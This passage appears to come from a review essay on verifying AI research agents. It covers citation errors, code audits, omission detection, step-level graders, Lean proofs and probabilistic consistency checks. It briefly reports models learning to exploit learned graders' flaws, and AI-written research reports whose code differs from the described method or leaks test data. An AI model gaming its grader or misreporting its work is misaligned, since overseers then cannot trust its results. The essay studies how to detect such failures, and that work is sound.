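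The method distinguishes four errors: an agent can make something up, rely on material that had no citation, omit citations, or cite only some of the sources it used. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports, and most of these were citation mistakes rather than inventions. But when the judge tested each agent's sentences separately, it found errors in 71% of the researcher agents' sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's. Much of the researcher agents' faulty work may never reach the report. The method also works backward from the final report and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator drops the citation, it counts only the orchestrator's error.

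Human annotators labelled 50 sentences and agreed with the judge's verdict on 76% of them. The judge is therefore accurate enough to help reviewers decide where to look, but not to settle an individual case. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to 69.6%, though each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points.

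### Rerunning the code

When an agent's evidence is an experiment, a log can show that some code ran, but someone has to rerun the code to check whether it produces the reported result. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that carries out machine learning research and writes it up.

Shen and colleagues could audit only 96. For 79 of the others, a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and the rest lacked the code or the report. They classed these as unverifiable rather than wrong. The 96 may not be typical of the whole collection.

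In 28 of the 96 repositories, the code did not match the report. The most common problem was that the method differed substantially from its description (10 repositories), followed by test data or answers leaking into model development (7). The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code did not match the report. One report, for example, credited a technique with reducing the error in estimates of treatment effects, but the code implemented a different technique. A checker who only reran the experiment would have reproduced the number without noticing that the explanation was false.

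A failed rerun can also mislead. One repository listed an image quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the auditors could not run the full procedure and had no grounds for calling the result false.

Shen and colleagues' auditing agent, ReAgent, reached the right verdict on both the code and the rerun for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for OpenAI's Codex running on the same model. They established the right verdicts by hand, which is slow, but ReAgent still makes too many mistakes to replace that work.

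### What the agent never looked for

Omission is the hardest failure to detect because a log doesn't show the queries that the assistant should have sent. If the assistant never searched for a third trial, its log may look the same as it would if no third trial existed.

LLM judges are bad at noticing missing information, even when they have a complete record to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations, then removed a fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. Eight judge designs read the transcripts and scored the notes. They scored the flawed copy lower than the original 79% to 94% of the time when it contained a false or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% expected by chance.

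Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of complete ones. A research report has no transcript, so a checker needs another way to establish what the agent could have found.

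A checker could compare the log with a reference list. For the drug question, this could be a public trial registry, since US law requires companies to register most drug trials soon after they begin. If the registry lists a third trial that is missing from the log, anyone can confirm the omission.

Xiao and colleagues use such a list to measure how far selective reading shifts a conclusion. They score each document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). Suppose a list contains six trials that fully favour the drug and four that fully oppose it, for an average of 0.2. An agent that reads only four of the favourable trials sees an average of 1. On 200 questions from medical reviews, the researchers gave agents the same documents with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. The order alone moved the average score of the documents the agents read by 0.24.

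Their correction starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search, and adjusts it by how wrong the predictions were for the documents that the agent opened:

estimate = average predicted score + average over the planned search rounds of [actual score − predicted score] ÷ [number of documents × chance of opening this one × chance of reaching this round]

The division gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open, because they represent similar ones that it left unread. In a list of ten, if the agent is certain to reach the round, an error is multiplied by five for a document with a 2% chance of selection and by a fifth for one with a 50% chance. Xiao and colleagues apply only part of this adjustment, since a few unlikely documents could otherwise have a large effect on the result.

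On the medical questions, the correction reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.158 and the effect of document order from 0.24 to 0.15. It worked much better with a public research agent on a different set of questions, cutting the error by 60%. But it requires the probability of each choice, which an ordinary log does not contain. If a quarter of the documents had no chance of being opened, the method can give only a range 0.5 wide. It also can't correct for anything missing from the list.

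A checker can instead plant evidence for the model to find. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 questions, each answerable from two separate chains of business records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The researchers added a single ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 89% to 1%. In the logs, agents searched less when they adopted the false answer, and some had already received the records that refuted it.

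*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) removes facts from an agent's normal tool results and provides another tool that returns them on request. A checker can see in the log whether the agent detected the gap and requested the missing facts. With planted material, the checker knows exactly what the agent should have found, which is rare. But these tests measure how an agent tends to behave in a constructed setting, and can't establish whether a particular report on a real drug left something out. The results also vary with the software around the model. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points on DRNoise in one research framework and 48 in another.

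When a real report has no reference list, the remaining option is a second search by a person or model that hasn't seen the first. This can reveal relevant trials that the first search missed. The overlap between the searches also helps estimate how many trials both missed, in the same way that ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the first search finds 12 relevant trials and the second finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The first search found 80% of the second's trials. If it also found about 80% of all relevant trials, the total is about 15. Together the searches found 14, so they missed about one.

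This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two models that send similar queries to the same search engine will tend to miss the same trials, and the large overlap in their results will make the evidence look more complete than it is. If 30 trials exist but the engine covers only 15 of them, the calculation can give a total of 15.

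## Checking an argument step by step

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number and gets 1/4, which is correct even though the step is wrong. The same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, about twice its true value.

A teacher who marks only the answer gives full credit when a method that usually fails happens to get it right. Checking each step catches the mistake and shows the pupil where it is. Some work, such as a proof, can only be checked this way because it has no short answer to compare with a key. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hard2Verify* that a marker therefore has to decide whether each step is correct and sufficiently supported.

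The drug assistant's conclusion also has to follow from what it found, even if its sources are real and its search is thorough.

### Four ways a step can fail

Researchers have used many overlapping terms for the quality of a step. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort them into four criteria:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it. If a document gives 1955 as the year Einstein died, a step that gives 1965 is ungrounded.
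- Validity: the step contains no error of inference. If earlier steps put Einstein's birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, then 1965 is invalid, whatever the documents contain.
- Coherence: earlier steps supply what this one needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from. (This differs from coherence among beliefs, which concerns whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of logic and probability.)
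- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

Crossing out the sixes fails the validity test but passes the other three. The digits come from the question, nothing is missing, and the step leads straight to the right answer.

Validity has more than one definition. In mathematics, researchers usually ask whether the calculation or deduction is correct. In factual tasks, some require each new step to follow logically from the earlier ones, while others only require that it not contradict them. Coherence is the most subjective of the four, because readers differ in how much they need spelled out. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step stating that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of annotators marked this step as necessary and another marked it as unnecessary.

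### How step graders work

A step grader reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, then scores each step, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. Researchers call the trained versions process reward models, because developers can also use the scores as rewards to train other models.

The most direct way to train a model to check each step is with human labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. Labelling steps by hand is slow, and difficult subjects need expert labellers.

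*MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method that takes less work because it needs only the final answer to each problem. A model takes a solution up to a certain step and completes it many times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so 14 out of 16 gives a score of 0.875.

This method measures whether a step helps the model reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. The pupil's invalid step of crossing out the sixes leaves 1/4, so every completion would succeed and the step would score a perfect 1. A valid step towards a difficult proof could score close to 0 if the model can't finish the proof. Human labels therefore still matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on automatically generated labels did very poorly at finding the first error in a solution.

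Researchers can also give a general-purpose model instructions for checking an argument instead of training one to do it. One set of instructions, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), tells the model to read from the beginning, check that each claim is correct and follows from earlier ones, and stop at the first error or unjustified leap. The model must quote the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it, so a human reviewer can check its judgment.

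A grader then has to turn the step scores into a verdict on the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step was correct. Ten steps at 95% give 60%, and thirty give 21%, so a long solution can get a low score even if no single step looks doubtful. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty for length. A grader can also report the first step that scores below a threshold, such as 50%, which is more useful to a person who wants to know where to look.

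A learned grader that works well on ordinary solutions may fail once developers train a model to score well with it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can learn to exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts learned graders with programmed checks, which apply a fixed test and so have no learned biases to exploit.

### Early results

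Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used grade-school problems and took each model's most common answer from 96 attempts. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% wrong. But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the second model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the first's.

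Adding a trained grader, both to improve the model and to choose among its solutions, cut this rate to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. That grader learned only from whether final answers were right, yet graders of this kind agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels used to train them. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may hold only for simple problems like theirs. The 3.4% is also uncertain, since it would be 0% if an error counted only when both human raters saw it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

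Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 step labels. For each of 500 competition problems, a grader trained on these labels chose one of up to 1,860 solutions, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, its choice was right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a grader trained on final answers. The comparison showed that step labels could help, though current models do far better on such problems. Because Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers, some may still have contained bad steps.

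### How often right answers contain wrong steps

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well graders judge the individual steps of a solution. They collected 3,400 solutions from 12 open models, and experts with doctoral-level training marked only the earliest error in each, because the steps after an error are hard to judge. If a solution wrongly finds that x is 2, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid but still produce a wrong answer.

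The share of correct answers with at least one faulty step rose with difficulty:

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These models are now old, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree. The percentages also include errors that did not affect the answer.

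Newer evidence suggests this last point matters a great deal. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error concerned a side issue, and in seven it was a slip too small to change the answer.

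Only two solutions depended on a faulty argument. One was for a question about whether fitting a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency of a violin. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass.

So recent models may fairly often make an error somewhere on the way to a right answer, but the answer depends on the error much less often. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and these questions all had short answers. An error is more likely to invalidate a proof than to change a short answer. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

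### How well graders find the errors

Pandit and colleagues' benchmark was also much harder for graders. Like ProcessBench, it scores them by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. This average is zero if either accuracy is zero, so a grader that passes every solution scores 0, and one that is right half the time on both kinds scores 50. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading trained grader, scored 78 on ProcessBench but 37 on the new benchmark. GPT-5, prompted with instructions, scored highest, at 70.

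The weaker graders failed because they passed almost every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input, then treated it as proved in general. The human experts objected to this step, but the grader accepted it. Giving graders more time to reason helped substantially, but taking a majority vote among quick verdicts from the same model barely helped.

*PRIME* (2026) tests whether graders reject a right answer when the derivation doesn't agree with it. On engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), an arithmetic check and a model judge together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers.

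Newer graders are better at detecting that a solution is flawed. In Yeadon and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed physics solutions and only 4% of the flawless ones, without seeing the correct answers. Finding the exact step that is wrong is harder, and the eight graders tested did so in an average of 26% of flawed solutions. People struggle with this too. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

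Many benchmarks give the grader the correct answer. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, the graders' average accuracy, weighting flawed and flawless solutions equally, rose from 64% to 80%. Part of the rise came from fewer false alarms on flawless solutions. The graders also caught more errors in solutions with wrong answers, where comparing the two answers is enough to reveal a problem, but they became no better at finding errors in solutions with right answers. A program that only compared each final answer with the correct one would have scored 89%.

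Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions that reached a wrong answer and told the graders that this answer was known to be correct. Claude Fable 5 flagged 19% of these solutions, down from 83% when it saw no answer. When the researchers instead gave the graders flawless solutions along with false answers that conflicted with them, the graders flagged many more of these solutions, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a correct step in the middle of the argument.

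This can happen by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely had a wrong or defective official answer. Anyone who wants to test the reasoning should therefore hide the answer from the grader. Even then, the grader may have the same blind spots as the model it grades.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker replaces the grader's judgement with fixed rules. The best-known is Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel examines the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules. A fault in the search may waste time but can't produce a false theorem. The kernel could still accept a false theorem if it had a fault itself,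 so it helps to keep the kernel small and to run other checkers on the same proof.

The following proof builds on an example in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). It shows that A → (B → A), where the arrow means "if … then". In words, if A is true, it is still true when B is also true.

1. A (assumption)
2. B (assumption)
3. A (repeats line 1)
4. B → A (line 3 followed from assuming B, so drop that assumption)
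5. A → (B → A) (line 4 followed from assuming A, so drop that assumption)

To check line 4, a program only has to confirm that line 2 assumes B and that line 3 derives A under that assumption. It can do this without any information about what A and B mean. If line 3 were "not A", no rule would produce it and the program would reject the proof.

The pupil's method would fail in the same way. To cross out matching digits in Lean, the pupil would first have to prove that (10a + b)/(10b + c) equals a/c for any digits a, b and c. There is no such proof, because 16/62, for example, does not equal 1/2.

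In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an AI-discovered algorithm and a proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to find values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy many conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying all the combinations for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method must take exponential time on the hardest puzzles, and computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

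The record for Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". If the proof were in ordinary prose, that would be a good reason to wait for specialists to work through all of it before accepting it. With a Lean proof, people can know that the theorem holds before anyone understands the whole argument. Human checking takes longer to organise. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts that when an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper.

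### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and *Scientific American* reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That assurance applies only to the theorem as written in Lean, so someone still has to check that the Lean version expresses the intended claim.

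The fraction from the start of this section is a simple example. If someone types 16/64 = 1/4 into Lean without specifying the type of number, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers. Division then discards the remainder, so both sides equal 0 and the statement is true. Lean would also accept 16/64 = 1/5. Both proofs are valid, but they aren't about fractions. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by trying to prove something that should be false.

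For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the theorem proved in Lean differed from the one in OpenAI's paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the two running times. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent is n(log log n)/√(log n) in the paper and n(log log n)²/√(log n) in the Lean version, which allows a slightly slower algorithm. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's sharper bound.

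The computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked the Lean statement within a day of the announcement and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The refutation stands, but it doesn't imply that software will get faster.

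Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. The release that noze describes lists its twelve main statements and the axioms they use, so a reader can check the translation by reading those instead of 249 pages. The axioms need checking because Lean will accept a proof that assumes something false. At the time, AI agents had reviewed the release, but human peer review had not begun.

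Szeider's check covers one prominent theorem about a problem with a standard definition, so it doesn't show how often models mistranslate less familiar statements. Some informal questions have no single correct translation. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because its answer depended on a maximum number of load cycles, which the question didn't specify. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model formalising the question would have had to pick one, and the proof checker would have accepted a correct calculation from either.

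*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a compromise between prose and Lean. A model rewrites a proof as separate modules, checks each one, and then traces any errors back to the original steps. The checker then has less to read at a time, but both the rewriting and the checking still depend on a model's judgement.

### Arguments outside mathematics

Suppose the drug assistant writes, "Both trials succeeded, so the FDA will probably approve the drug." The checker has to supply the unstated premise that connects trials to approval. "The FDA approves every drug that succeeds in two trials" would make the conclusion certain, but it is false. "The FDA approves most such drugs" is more plausible, but then news of a failed third trial can overturn the conclusion. In a mathematical proof, adding premises can't make a valid argument invalid. Outside mathematics, a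 checker can be right to accept a step and still miss other evidence that overturns it.

Even in technical subjects, evaluators disagree about unstated premises. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a plausible claim as an error just because the model didn't justify it, but Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a step without sufficient support. The instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a grader for many subjects, are stricter still and count a step as bad if checking it would take detailed calculations or an obscure reference. This keeps the labels reliable, but in medicine it would penalise a correct step that relies on specialist evidence.

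Analogies are even harder to check. The MIRACLE prediction relied on the principle that similar trials tend to have similar results. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which similarities matter. The earlier trial excluded the patients MIRACLE enrolled, and no rule of logic determines whether that difference matters.

Some arguments weigh reasons against each other. If a drug prevents relapses but sometimes damages the liver, a checker can confirm both rates and any arithmetic based on them. But whether the benefit outweighs the harm also depends on how many prevented relapses would justify one case of liver damage, and two reviewers could answer that differently without either taking an invalid step.

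*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that work on trained graders still focuses mainly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. Its own grader assesses models that search for documents, checking both whether a step follows and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) grades the steps of biological laboratory protocols. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* observes that it is often unclear whether an AI agent's action is correct, so researchers estimate this from eventual outcomes. This has the same problem as the sixes, because an action can be a mistake and still turn out well.

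### Reasoning as the exact application of rules

*Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) defines reasoning as selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence to reach new beliefs, so checking reasoning always means checking rules. A step is valid if it exactly applies a rule the system currently holds. It is sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are also true. The paper uses "reasoning zombie" for a system that produces text resembling reasoning without following rules in this way. Reading the text may not be enough to identify one, because the written steps may not have produced the answer.

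This is a weaker notion of validity than the one in logic textbooks, where true premises must guarantee a true conclusion. A pupil who holds the rule "cross out matching digits" and applies it exactly is reasoning validly in this sense, even when 16/62 becomes 1/2. The reasoning is unsound because the rule is false. The distinction helps a teacher decide whether a pupil needs a better rule or more practice applying a good one.

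Lawrence and Maasch also consider the objection that only accuracy matters. They grant that accuracy is sometimes enough, but tests cover a limited range of cases, and a system that does well on them may fail when conditions change or something rare happens. The crossing-out method would get full marks on a test made up of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

A more serious difficulty is that most real arguments aren't deductive. Lawrence and Maasch's definition partly answers this, because it also covers Bayes' rule and systems of logic that allow a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. In the later version, *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), they emphasise that a system can learn its rules from data and revise them. When the drug assistant multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by a likelihood ratio of one third and gets 7 to 9, it applies Bayes' rule exactly, even though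 the one third is an estimate.

But Bayes' rule doesn't supply that estimate. An expert makes it by comparing the trial with others and judging which differences matter. If that judgement also counted as a rule, because it is a learned mapping from descriptions of trials to likelihood ratios, the check could never fail. A language model applies a learned mapping exactly whenever it computes the probabilities of the next token, so every answer it gives would be valid.

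The definition is useful only if someone states the rules independently of what the system does. Lawrence and Maasch therefore ask researchers to specify the rules for each problem they study. Researchers can do this for arithmetic, Bayes' rule or the statistical plan of a drug trial. For an analogy between two trials, a checker can at least make the assistant state the premise it relies on, such as "the excluded patients would have responded in the same way", so that an expert can dispute it.

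## Checking whether beliefs fit together

The drug assistant might give a 70% chance of FDA approval by December and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of approval by the following June. Any approval by December is also an approval by June, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. A checker can therefore tell that at least one of the answers is wrong without evaluating the trials or waiting for the FDA's decision.

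Supporters therefore consider consistency checks most useful where nobody knows the right answer, as with forecasts for decades ahead or systems that perform better than any human judge.

### From related questions to related answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form. The checker finds questions x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P, chosen so that the true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in a relation Q:

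if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

For the two dates, P is "the first event implies the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". People must be able to check both relations, but they don't have to know the true answers. If P holds and a model's answers break Q, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

In chess, a weak player can catch a much stronger one's errors by checking for consistency. The program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so people can't easily dispute its evaluation of a position. But even a beginner can see that rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change the position's value, and that a position is worth the same before and after a player's only legal move. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 0.6% of 200,000 pawnless positions, some rotation or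 reflection changed the score by more than 0.25. In 0.05% of 400,000 positions with only one legal move, playing that move changed the score by more than 0.25.

In a position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Discrepancies this large are rare, so finding them may require a targeted search. Fluri and colleagues used a search program that generated new positions from those with the largest discrepancies so far, and it found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

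They also tested forecasts by two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-3.5's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points in 53% of pairs, and GPT-4's in 11%. In a harder check, the models gave the probabilities of two events and of each event given the other, which Bayes' rule links. GPT-3.5 failed badly on 69% of these and GPT-4 on 59%, so complicated checks may still reveal errors after a model has learned to pass simple ones.

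Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so any violation of these rules is a real error. But the checks miss mistakes that only a rule that has exceptions would catch.

### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Answers can pass several separate checks and still be inconsistent as a group. For example, an assistant asked when the FDA will decide might give a 40% probability to this year, 40% to next year and 40% to some later date. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three add up to 120%.

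The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem in the 1930s that covers all such conflicts. It treats each stated probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and assumes that anyone can buy from the model or sell to it at that price. A Dutch book is a set of these bets that makes the model lose whatever happens. Here, a bettor could sell the assistant all three contracts for 1.20 and later pay out only 1.

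According to the theorem, a finite set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses the "if and only if". When no Dutch book exists, at least one probability distribution fits every answer, so no other consistency test of the same answers could find a fault. (The theorem concerns beliefs held at one time. Changes of belief need further rules.)

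Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. Their measure, the arbitrage profit, is the most that a bettor can be sure of winning per unit staked:

profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the best such result that any allowed set of bets can achieve. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor with a Dutch book could win any amount by betting more.

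In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would be between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high or the others are too low. A bettor can buy a third of a contract on each of the two narrow ranges for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the purchases pays a third, which is what the bettor owes on the sale. If it lands elsewhere, no contract pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111.

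The same number also measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast:

profit = min over probability distributions π of [ max over events i of |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ| ]

The profit is also the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to move for the answers to fit together. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and the first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the model's answers must be off by 1.1 percentage points or more, though the profit sets no upper limit on the error.

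### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name. It then estimated the probability of 14 events, made up of four ranges for the next day's return and combinations of those ranges. The model received each question in a separate conversation, as if from a different user.

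The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So in an average set of answers from Mistral Small 3.2, at least one probability was wrong by about 20 percentage points. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could explain no more than 0.00005. Chance variation doesn't explain much either, because 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

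The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Brier scores varied much less than profits, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models could be separated with statistical confidence by Brier score, compared with 101 by profit. A checker can therefore rank models by coherence with far fewer questions than by accuracy. The correlation is harder to interpret, because better models may be better at both coherence and forecasting. The training data of several models also extended past the test dates, so they may have known some of the outcomes.

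Questions that link several events exposed more incoherence. When the researchers asked about two stocks and added questions about their joint returns, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. Sets whose answers had to satisfy one more equation still gave higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

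These checks can be run before the outcome is known. The researchers also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy until the late 2020s at the earliest.

### The same test for choices

Andrews proposes similar tests for what models choose. They rely on theorems with the same "if and only if" form as de Finetti's.

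A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows when a fixed set of preferences can explain a series of purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears. On each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $8, so on Monday it appears to prefer the first basket and on Tuesday the second. No fixed set of preferences explains both choices, at least if the model prefers more fruit to less. One common index of consistency would score these choices 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, but the study tested only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so tests with more goods or budgets might find more violations.

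A later theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. It applies to a model that divides its money between a contract that pays if the FDA approves a drug and one that pays if it doesn't. If the model buys more of the approval contract than of the other when their prices are equal, it should buy at least as much of the approval contract as of the other when the approval contract is cheaper. A model that broke this rule might still give coherent probabilities when asked, but no single belief about the drug could explain its bets. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

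### Whether consistency brings accuracy

If incoherent answers must contain an error, making them coherent might improve them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten rules and a range of forecasters built on the models of the time.

Violations of some rules predicted forecasters' accuracy well. One such rule is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, should equal the probability of both. Across forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke it more were, if anything, more accurate. With all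 ten rules combined, the arbitrage measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to enforce consistency. Their system asked a forecaster several related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules they enforced, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

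That result seems to conflict with a theorem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whatever happens. For the assistant that gave 70% to approval and 45% to refusal, the nearest coherent pair is 62.5% and 37.5%, assuming one or the other is certain. Moving to that pair improves the average score over both questions from 0.146 to 0.141 if the FDA approves the drug, and from 0.396 to 0.391 if it refuses.

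But the theorem guarantees an improvement only for the questions taken together. If the FDA approves the drug, the score on the approval question alone gets worse, from 0.09 to 0.14, because the correction gave equal weight to a good answer and a bad one.

A better correction would use the reasons behind each answer. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made with the help of news searches and generated related questions for each one. They then trained a smaller model to read the probabilities and reasoning for the whole group and revise them together. The training rewarded both accuracy and consistency. On questions published after the smaller model's release, they compared this method with simpler ones:

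| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
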